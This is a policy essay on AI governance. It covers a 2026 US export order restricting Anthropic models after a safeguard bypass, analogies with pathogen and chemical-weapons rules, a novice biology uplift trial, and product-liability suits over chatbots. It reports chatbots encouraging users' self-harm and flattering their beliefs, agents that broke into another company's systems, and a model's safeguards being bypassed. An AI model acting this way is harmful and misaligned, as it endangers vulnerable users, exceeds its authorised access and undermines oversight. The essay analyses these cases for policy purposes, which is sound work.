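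Kessler told the committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said BIS does not necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

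His answer on interagency review does not fully meet the objection from Congress. He compared the letter with the handling of licence applications, but the House members had asked about the separate process for deciding that a technology is "emerging". If ECRA requires that process before an interim control, skipping it undermines the first legal ground, regardless of how BIS usually handles letters. The military-intelligence ground would not be affected, because it does not depend on identifying an emerging technology.

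Kessler also expected the export order to influence other companies. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers that saw a competitor lose its newest product for 18 days may feel pressure to take part in the scheme.

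The only known lawsuit against the order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and restore its access before the loss of the model destroyed its business. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, it argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA, that Legion had a contractual right to use the model, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the complaint.

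Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the court never decided whether API access is an export. That question could stay undecided for some time, because a developer that receives such a letter loses revenue every day and can probably get its product back sooner by negotiating than by suing. A customer has more reason to sue, but loses that reason once the government lifts the restriction. Spencer Fane quotes Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer as saying that other companies still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

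### Foreign staff and defenders

The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from models that some of them had presumably helped build. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick exempted these employees on 26 June, two weeks into the shutdown, but only for Mythos 5. BIS had handled the problem better in January 2025, when it exempted most foreign employees of American companies from its control on model weights.

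A permanent rule of this kind would do more damage than an 18-day one. American AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world, and would have trouble hiring them if the company needed a licence before each one could use its newest model. The legal argument is still stronger for staff than for customers, because some employees handle the weights.

Security teams lost a tool they were using to repair software. By then, Anthropic's Mythos model had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). These totals show how much defenders used the model, but not how many flaws went unrepaired because of the order. Anthropic's older models stayed available and may have been nearly as good for simple flaws. Allied governments and companies were worse off than American ones because the 26 June exemption covered only approved US organisations. Axios'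 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss had weakened some allies' cyber capabilities.

The exemption showed a more practical way to apply export law to AI models. Anthropic could check whether a customer was on a list of approved organisations, even though it could not check each user's nationality. Commerce's approval also covered those organisations' foreign employees, so nationality no longer mattered for those users. This approach works for a model with a few hundred institutional customers but is much less suited to one that the public can use.

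### A fast power without a published standard

Speed is the strongest argument for the is-informed letter. If a new model were helping attackers break into power grids, a government could not spend months writing a rule. Commerce stopped access to Fable 5 on the same evening it sent the letter. The threat of penalties also gave Anthropic a reason to comply first and argue afterwards. The letter worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers it controlled.

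An emergency power does not have to be secret, however. Commerce did not publish the letter, and the public learned its wording only after reporters obtained copies. Other developers could not tell which ability or kind of safeguard failure would bring them a similar letter. The House members asked Lutnick for this information, including whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard and what Anthropic had to do to end the restriction. Secrecy can protect the details of a vulnerability, but it is hard to see why the test a model has to pass should also be secret.

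The letter of 30 June contained no standard either. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick based the withdrawal on Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, but he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic separately offered the government early access to important new models, technical staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. The government therefore gained continuing influence over Anthropic's future releases through an agreement whose full terms are not public.

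Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to grade failures like the one in June. Their draft would score a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much more effort an attack would need, and how easily others could discover the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two. The scale addresses what the two sides disagreed about. But the companies would be grading failures in their own products, so officials would need to test the scores independently.

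In *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, Swift (2026) reports that Kessler described the order as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Asked whether the administration would publish rules for the industry, Kessler said, "I think that's going to happen." Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could issue such rules under existing export law by placing models with certain technical features in the temporary category BIS used for satellite-image software in 2020. Every developer could then read the rule before releasing a model. BIS would first have to define the dangerous ability in words or numbers, which it avoided in June by naming two products.

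## What can AI borrow from biological and chemical dual-use rules?

Regulators of biology and chemistry have spent decades writing the kind of definition that the Commerce Department avoided in June 2026. They have tried lists of materials, lists of experiments, tests of purpose and checks on customers. Governments and AI companies have already copied some of these methods.

### Reviewing experiments before they start

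The United States has two systems for dangerous pathogens. The first, the Federal Select Agent Program, is backed by statute. Anyone who keeps one of several dozen listed pathogens or toxins must register with the government, accept inspections and send staff for an FBI check, regardless of who funds the work. The second governs which experiments researchers do, mostly through funding agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which make review a condition of their grants.

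From 2012, this second system covered projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins in any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. The funder had to weigh each project's benefits against its risks and agree a plan to reduce the risks. Universities later had to set up their own review committees. A May 2024 policy "vastly" expanded the agents and experiments that needed review, according to COGR, an association of research universities. It also added a higher tier of review for work likely to make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic.

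The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) gave 6 May 2025 as the 2024 policy's effective date. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy within 120 days. He also halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger harmful properties. According to the University of Maine, NIH ended its support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspended the rest.

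The replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, drops the list of pathogens and applies to any biological agent. It names seven outcomes, including greater harm, easier spread, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen. It bars federal funding for experiments that seek one of these outcomes, or have a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously damage society.

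Suppose a virologist plans a study that might unintentionally make a virus more transmissible. She must declare this risk in writing, and a committee of at least five experts at her university helps her assess the risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the study, a new independent body reviews it and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. That body can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers reported no such risk. A university that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

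Much of this was still being set up in early December 2026. The policy gave funding agencies until 17 November to issue guidance to universities, which have until 16 January 2027 to form their committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the agencies have issued guidance and the review system is in place. The suspensions cover 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *Why the New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026).

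In the same article, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, warns that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Their worries seem reasonable, because a researcher could look up a pathogen on the old list but now has to predict how reviewers will read "significant negative societal consequences". Tuberculosis is a hard case because it kills many people but spreads slowly and is treatable. A list, however, cannot include a pathogen that nobody has made yet.

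### A scientific paper that needed an export licence

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson writes that the 2026 policy rules out federal funding for experiments like the two that caused an international dispute in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread more easily between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human influenza. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

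In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that the journals leave out key details, which it feared someone could use to cause great harm. A Dutch minister, however, thought the state could block publication by refusing an export licence, according to *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. The government reasoned that the paper contained technology on the EU's dual-use control list, and that sending it to a journal in Washington would export that technology.

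EU rules exempt basic scientific research, but Dutch officials decided that the exemption did not cover Fouchier's work. He at first refused to apply for an export licence, saying "We do not want to create a precedent here", according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He could have faced up to six years in prison. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. By then the US board had reversed its position and supported publication of revised versions of both papers, which appeared in full that spring and summer.

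Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to require a licence. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court held that exceptions to the control should be read strictly and that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether their work counts as basic research. The Amsterdam appeal court annulled this ruling in 2015. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that Erasmus had no case to bring, because it had applied for the licence and received it. The Dutch government regarded this outcome as support for its approach, but the appeal court had not decided whether a scientific paper needs an export licence, so the main legal question stayed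 open, as it did in the encryption and Anthropic disputes.

Fouchier's case also shows that a government can achieve little by acting at the moment of publication. The virus already existed, reviewers had read the paper, and Kawaoka's group had independently reached a similar result. Kawaoka needed no licence to send his paper to a journal in London, because US export rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish. If the Dutch government had refused Fouchier a licence, it might at most have kept some details from the public.

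The US board's original proposal also had a practical problem. If the journals published incomplete papers, someone had to give the missing details to flu researchers who needed them, and nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. In March 2012, before the dispute was settled, the US government issued its policy on reviewing risky projects before and during the work. This was a sensible change because a funder can ask for a safer experiment at those stages, and published results cannot be recalled.

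AI developers that keep their weights private can give vetted users fuller access to a model's abilities than the public gets, which the journals could not do. But a developer deciding whether to publish its weights faces a choice much like the journals'.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons whether or not the chemicals in them are listed, and it also lists certain chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and ingredients with almost no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Companies declare production above certain amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit plants to check these declarations. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1.

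The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It allows a waterworks to use chlorine but prohibits putting it in a bomb, even though chlorine is not on the convention's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals. The nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was not on the schedules either. The convention already prohibited its use, and in 2019 the member states added its chemical group to the schedules.

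The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, and its purpose-based ban make up for each other's weaknesses. Inspectors could not check every factory that handles a toxic substance, so they use the schedules to decide where to look, and the ban covers any other chemical intended for weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines its ban by purpose, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

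An AI law could combine the same two parts. It could require developers to declare and test models above a certain size, and separately forbid anyone to build, adapt or use any AI system to help make weapons of mass destruction. The ban would also apply to small models and unforeseen abilities. Export catch-all controls and criminal statutes already cover much of what the ban would prohibit, since they forbid helping a weapons programme.

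A purpose test is much less useful against the developer of a general-purpose model, who intends no attack. Chemical inspectors can infer purpose from quantities, because a factory that holds tonnes of an ingredient and has no customers for it is suspicious. The closest equivalents for AI would be unusual patterns of use or a model trained specially for a suspicious task. A company can look for these on its own servers, but not on computers that other people control.

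Broad wording can also cause trouble in court. US prosecutors used the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned her conviction, holding that Congress had not clearly meant the law to reach a local assault. An AI ban with similarly broad wording would probably need to set a minimum level of harm.

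### Checking the order and the customer

Researchers can order custom-made DNA from companies. Companies that screen their orders compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and verify that the customer is a real person or institution with a plausible need for it. If the sequence raises no concern, the order ships with little delay. Otherwise, an expert at the company asks about the project, and the company can refuse the order.

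Many large providers have screened voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal grants to buy only from providers that screen, and Trump's May 2025 order called for revising this framework. Companies whose customers had no federal grants could still skip the checks. In June 2026 a group of technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), they warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors.

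The executives stand to benefit from a rule that applies to another industry, but their argument does not depend on whether AI companies are careful. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from an open-weight model still needs materials, and a DNA company can refuse to sell those materials even though no AI company can withdraw the model.

AI companies can use the same two checks to control access to their models. A classifier serves as the sequence check, letting ordinary questions through and blocking those that come close to weapons work. A vaccine laboratory that the classifier keeps blocking could then prove its identity, describe its work and get access to a less restricted version. Anthropic's Project Glasswing already gave vetted security organisations such access to Mythos 5.

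Customer checks would probably transfer better than order checks. A university can confirm that someone works in its virology department, whether that person is buying DNA or using a model. A DNA order is a fixed sequence that software can compare with a database, but users can word a chatbot question in many ways, and it may look harmless until they combine the answer with others. Neither DNA providers nor AI companies can see what their customers request from competitors.

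### From "dual-use research" to "dual-use foundation models"

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 borrowed the vocabulary of these rules. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that developers had trained on broad data, that had at least tens of billions of parameters and many uses, and that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

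- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its safeguards kept users from using these abilities. This was wise because safeguards can fail, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5.

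The order required companies developing such models to tell the Commerce Department about their training, their protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. Whether a company had to report depended on training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order thus combined a focus on dangerous outcomes with a measurable trigger, much as the chemical convention combines a purpose test with schedules.

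President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but US rules on investment in Chinese AI companies still set a lower threshold for biological models. The rules prohibit certain investments, and for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data the prohibition starts at 10²⁴ operations, according to Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026).

Developers have meanwhile written their own thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI treated a model's biological and chemical capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Its higher "Critical" level included helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic had a similar threshold for significant help to people with a basic technical background. Each company promised stronger safeguards once a model reached its threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not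 rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July.

Like the 2026 research policy, these thresholds define danger by outcome and require whoever wants to proceed to do the first assessment. The virologist's declaration, however, goes to an outside body that can recommend against funding and may audit her even if she reports no risk. The AI companies wrote their own thresholds and decided whether a model had reached them, although government institutes also tested some models.

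### Does AI actually help a novice in the laboratory?

An experiment can test whether a model meets a threshold based on help to novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus that does not cause disease.

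Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but this difference was not statistically significant either. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

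This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into capable virologists. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn many laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. The result also casts doubt on thresholds based on written tests, because models that outperformed experts on such tests gave beginners only modest help with laboratory work.

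However, the trial cannot rule out that AI gave dangerous help. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. They also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps at which AI could help or a supplier could stop them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

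A larger problem for policy is that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's wording gives a number. Whether AI that makes success 1.4 times as likely is a "significant" help depends on how many people might try and how much damage one success could do, which a laboratory trial cannot measure. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their last session, and several of the companies' newer models had already come out. Their results give no direct evidence about the models of late 2026. A developer that waited for such a trial before each release would delay every model by months, so companies have to decide on weaker evidence and choose how cautious to be.

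### Lists, laboratories and grants

General-purpose AI has no equivalent of a list of dangerous pathogens. Regulators can name a few grave dangers, as Biden's order did, but every large model has some abilities relevant to each of them, along with thousands of harmless ones. A funder can refuse one experiment without stopping the rest of a laboratory's work, but a government that withholds a model also takes away its help with programming, translation and medical research. This is a good reason to restrict particular abilities through classifiers and vetted access, and to withhold a whole model only when those safeguards fail badly.

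The larger mismatch is that federal agencies pay for much of American biology research, and can therefore set conditions without a new law, while private investors and customers pay for frontier AI. Even in biology, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation, according to the 2026 policy. The policy requires universities that receive federal life-science money to report risky work even when others fund it, but it only encourages companies without such money to set up similar oversight. The government could attach conditions to its AI contracts, but a company could turn the contract down.

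The 2026 policy also contains little about AI itself. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country or institution of concern is involved. It does apply when a researcher proposes to make what the computer designed. A physical experiment is easier to find and stop than a calculation. But the policy leaves the design stage to AI developers, although the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. A private group with no federal funding could carry out both stages without any review under the policy.

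The Select Agent Program is a better model for frontier AI than the grant rules because its duties come from a statute and apply to private laboratories, which must also report losses and releases. Congress could require anyone who trains a model above a compute threshold to register, secure the weights, vet the staff who can copy them and submit to inspection. This would be easier in one respect than in biology, because only a few companies train such models, while hundreds of laboratories hold listed pathogens. But registration would not help with published weights, and Congress would have to keep updating the threshold.

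## Is an AI system a product under liability law?

A court has to decide whether an AI system is a product before it can decide whether a defect in the system injured someone. Judges developed product liability law for objects such as cars and water heaters, and OpenAI argues that this law does not cover ChatGPT. European Union legislation treats software as a product if a company puts it on the market after 9 December 2026.

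### Three kinds of defect

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and most states recognise three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its design, like the one car in 10,000 that leaves the factory with a cracked brake line. It has a design defect if the design is unreasonably dangerous, in which case every car of that model has the same fault. It has a warning defect if the seller failed to tell users about a risk they could have avoided.

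Courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court compares the danger with the cost of removing it. Many states also require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the manufacturer could have sold without making the product much worse or more expensive.

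Florida's Supreme Court chose the consumer expectations test in 2015 and does not require plaintiffs to show an alternative design. California allows either that test or a risk-utility test. Under risk-utility, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. These rules help plaintiffs, and the best-known chatbot suits are in those two states.

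### A chatbot and a vulnerable user

Suppose a 19-year-old with depression talks to a chatbot every night for months. He starts by asking for help with coursework and later writes that he wants to hurt himself. The chatbot agrees that nobody understands him, advises him not to tell his sister, and finally encourages him to hurt himself. He does, survives, and sues the developer.

A manufacturing-defect claim would probably fail, because every user gets the same model and it ran as the developer built it. The claim would be stronger if an error had switched off a crisis filter on the server that handled his conversations. His lawyers might argue that the answers broke the developer's published rules for the model's behaviour and so departed from the intended design. But developers know that trained models do not follow such rules perfectly, so this is really a design claim that the developer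 released a model that broke them too often.

The consumer expectations test suits the plaintiff better. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on it, arguing that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The developer could reply that people have no settled expectations of such a new technology, and California limits the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. But people don't need technical knowledge to expect that a homework tool won't encourage self-harm.

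For the risk-utility test, the plaintiff might propose a second AI system that reads the whole conversation, stops it when the danger grows and offers a crisis line. Suppose this would cost $30 million a year, including the harm of interrupting people who were in no danger, and would prevent ten injuries a year with an average loss of $5 million. The developer would have avoided $30 million in costs but left $50 million of harm in place, and a court could find the design defective. It could reach the opposite result if the system cut off thousands of lonely people who benefit from talking at night. The developer would hold most of the data needed to estimate these figures.

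Finally, he could claim that the developer knew its safeguards weakened in long conversations and failed to warn him. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in ChatGPT in August 2025. He would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. That is easier for a parent who could have taken a child's phone away than for a depressed adult who might have ignored the warning.

### Where proof becomes difficult

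A plaintiff who sues over a chatbot's harmful answers needs to show that its design produced them and that a safer design was feasible. The plaintiff does not need to explain the model's inner workings. Nobody can point to the few numbers among billions that caused an answer, as an engineer can point to a cracked brake line. An expert could instead run the plaintiff's conversation through both designs, which would require access to the model, its hidden instructions and its filters. American courts can order a company to hand over such evidence, but usually only if the claim survives a motion to dismiss. Early rulings on whether a chatbot is a product therefore matter even though they do not establish fault.

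A model's output is partly random, so the same conversation may go differently the next time. The saved log still records what the chatbot told this user, so the randomness mainly affects the proof that an alternative design would have prevented his injury. Suppose the original version gives a harmful answer in 40 of 1,000 repeated runs and the alternative does so in 4. On the simplest assumptions, the probability that the alternative would have prevented the injury is 1 − 4/40, or 90 per cent, which easily meets the standard of more likely than not. If the alternative gives 30 harmful answers, the probability is only 25 per cent and the user loses, even though the developer could have made the model safer.

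OpenAI changes ChatGPT often, whereas car makers rarely change a car after selling it. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit in which the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin attributes his mental illness and suicide to ChatGPT after its upgrade to the GPT-4o model. Plaintiffs like these have to establish which version was running during each conversation, and the company may have retired it by the time of trial. They may also want to use a later fix as evidence that the old version was defective. Federal courts do not admit fixes for that purpose, because they do not want to discourage repairs, but California's state courts do in strict liability cases.

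Causation is often the hardest element to prove when a chatbot user hurts himself, because he chose to do so. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act for which others are not liable, with exceptions for hospitals and others with custody of the person. In a suit over a shooting, the causal chain from the chatbot to the victim also includes another person's crime.

Some plaintiffs have no physical injury. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because New York law requires physical injury for product liability, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains. The same rule could defeat a claim in New York if a chatbot caused the plaintiff delusions but no physical injury.

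### What American courts have decided

When a company asks a court to dismiss a suit at the start, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would allow the claim. A plaintiff who wins this ruling must still prove those allegations. If the parties settle, the case ends without the court deciding who was right.

| Case | Main claims | Ruling so far | Stage in early December 2026 |
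|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (federal court, Florida) | Design defect, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive practices | May 2025: nearly all claims may proceed | Settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and 32 other coordinated suits (state court, San Francisco) | Strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death | February 2026: one judge will handle the cases together | Pending |
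| Soelberg estate's suit against OpenAI (federal court, California) | Responsibility for a murder-suicide | April 2026: may proceed alongside a related state case | Pending |
| Florida State University shooting suits (federal court, Florida) | Negligence, product liability, negligent entrustment | None on whether ChatGPT is a product | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*, and he died moments after one of them asked him to "come home". Character Technologies argued that strict product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's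 *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. But it treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The defects she alleged included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to block indecent content, and the chatbots' human mannerisms. A Florida trial court had made the same distinction between an app and its content when a pedestrian claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver who hit him.

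A chatbot's design is hard to separate from its words. Character.AI's chatbots seem human partly because they write "uhm" and insist that they are real people, so this design feature consists partly of words. The judge reasoned that design choices had made the harmful conversations possible, but either party could say that about almost any harmful sentence a chatbot writes.

The judge also found that the company might owe a duty of care even though it never had custody of the boy, because it had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and could control that risk. She let the failure-to-warn claim proceed because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger. The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google remained a defendant as the alleged maker of a component because Garcia claimed that it had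 contributed the underlying technology and the computing power. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer could be liable for a harmful app that another company built on its model, provided that the model was itself defective or the developer took a substantial part in building it into the app.

The parties settled in January 2026, before the court reached the merits. The ruling did answer the product question, but only on assumed facts and without binding other courts. Mondaq's article understates the ruling by describing the question as having remained open. Law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

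*Raine* is further from an answer. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide at 16. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying he had misused ChatGPT. In February 2026 a judge coordinated the case with eleven others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that of the eight cases in the original request, five concerned deaths and only two concerned minors, so age checks would not have addressed most of them. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December there were 33 suits, and that a central dispute was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

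The Soelberg case began after a man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly because ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal suit duplicated the state one. In April 2026 the federal judge disagreed because a design might encourage harm to others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

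The Florida State University suits test product liability on a different kind of conversation. A gunman killed two people there in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, alleges that ChatGPT gave the accused man tactical advice and "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or lacked a design that could recognise the threat, according to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026). OpenAI replied publicly that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find online and had not encouraged the crime.

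A survivor filed another suit in August (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In September, OpenAI argued in one of the cases that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). On 21 October, it asked the court to dismiss three suits, adding that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one (Field 2026). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and OpenAI moved to dismiss the amended versions in late November (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

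State governments have found grounds to sue that depend less on whether an AI system is a product. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that those eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. Consumer protection laws generally forbid deceptive claims about services as well as goods. Iowa also objects to OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, some of which broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July.

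### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects Facebook, for example, when a user posts a libel. The defence fits chatbots poorly because the developer's own model generates the answer. OpenAI could argue that an answer only repeats other people's websites. That argument might work for a quoted passage but is much less plausible for months of personal conversation.

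Stan (2026) states in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have already rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots. *Garcia* is not an example, since the judge did not discuss Section 230. There is clearer evidence from social media, where a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube on 9 June 2026 for harm to a child. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the child regardless of the content on it. She used the same distinction between design and content to reject a free-speech defence. Meta expects to win on appeal.

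A social media company can change how its feed scrolls without altering anyone's post, but a chatbot's developer cannot separate design from content in this way, because training shapes what the chatbot writes. If a plaintiff complains that a model is sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and confirms what they already believe, the alleged design defect is a tendency to write certain sentences. Chatbot companies therefore have a weaker Section 230 defence than social media companies but potentially a stronger free-speech defence.

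In *Garcia*, the judge let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters but had not explained why words assembled by a language model express anything. The judge drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company that lets an AI system moderate content is still making an expressive choice.

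*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar suits against other media for decades. The criticism is fair. The judge focused on whether the chatbot's output was expressive, but a reader's interest in an answer does not obviously depend on whether a person wrote it.

Even so, protected speech can lead to liability. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI has made no similar concession, and the gunman's alleged questions were mostly about facts. Free speech is therefore a more serious obstacle for the university suits than for *Raine*, where the parents complain about the way ChatGPT treated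 their son.

### Are information and services different?

One objection to calling a chatbot a product is that it supplies information. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability to the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia, after two people relied on it, ate what they picked and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that authors might stop writing if they had to pay for every harmful mistake. Another objection is that a chatbot is a service. Courts usually judge doctors and other service providers by whether they took reasonable care, because providers tailor their work to each person and cannot guarantee the result. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings.

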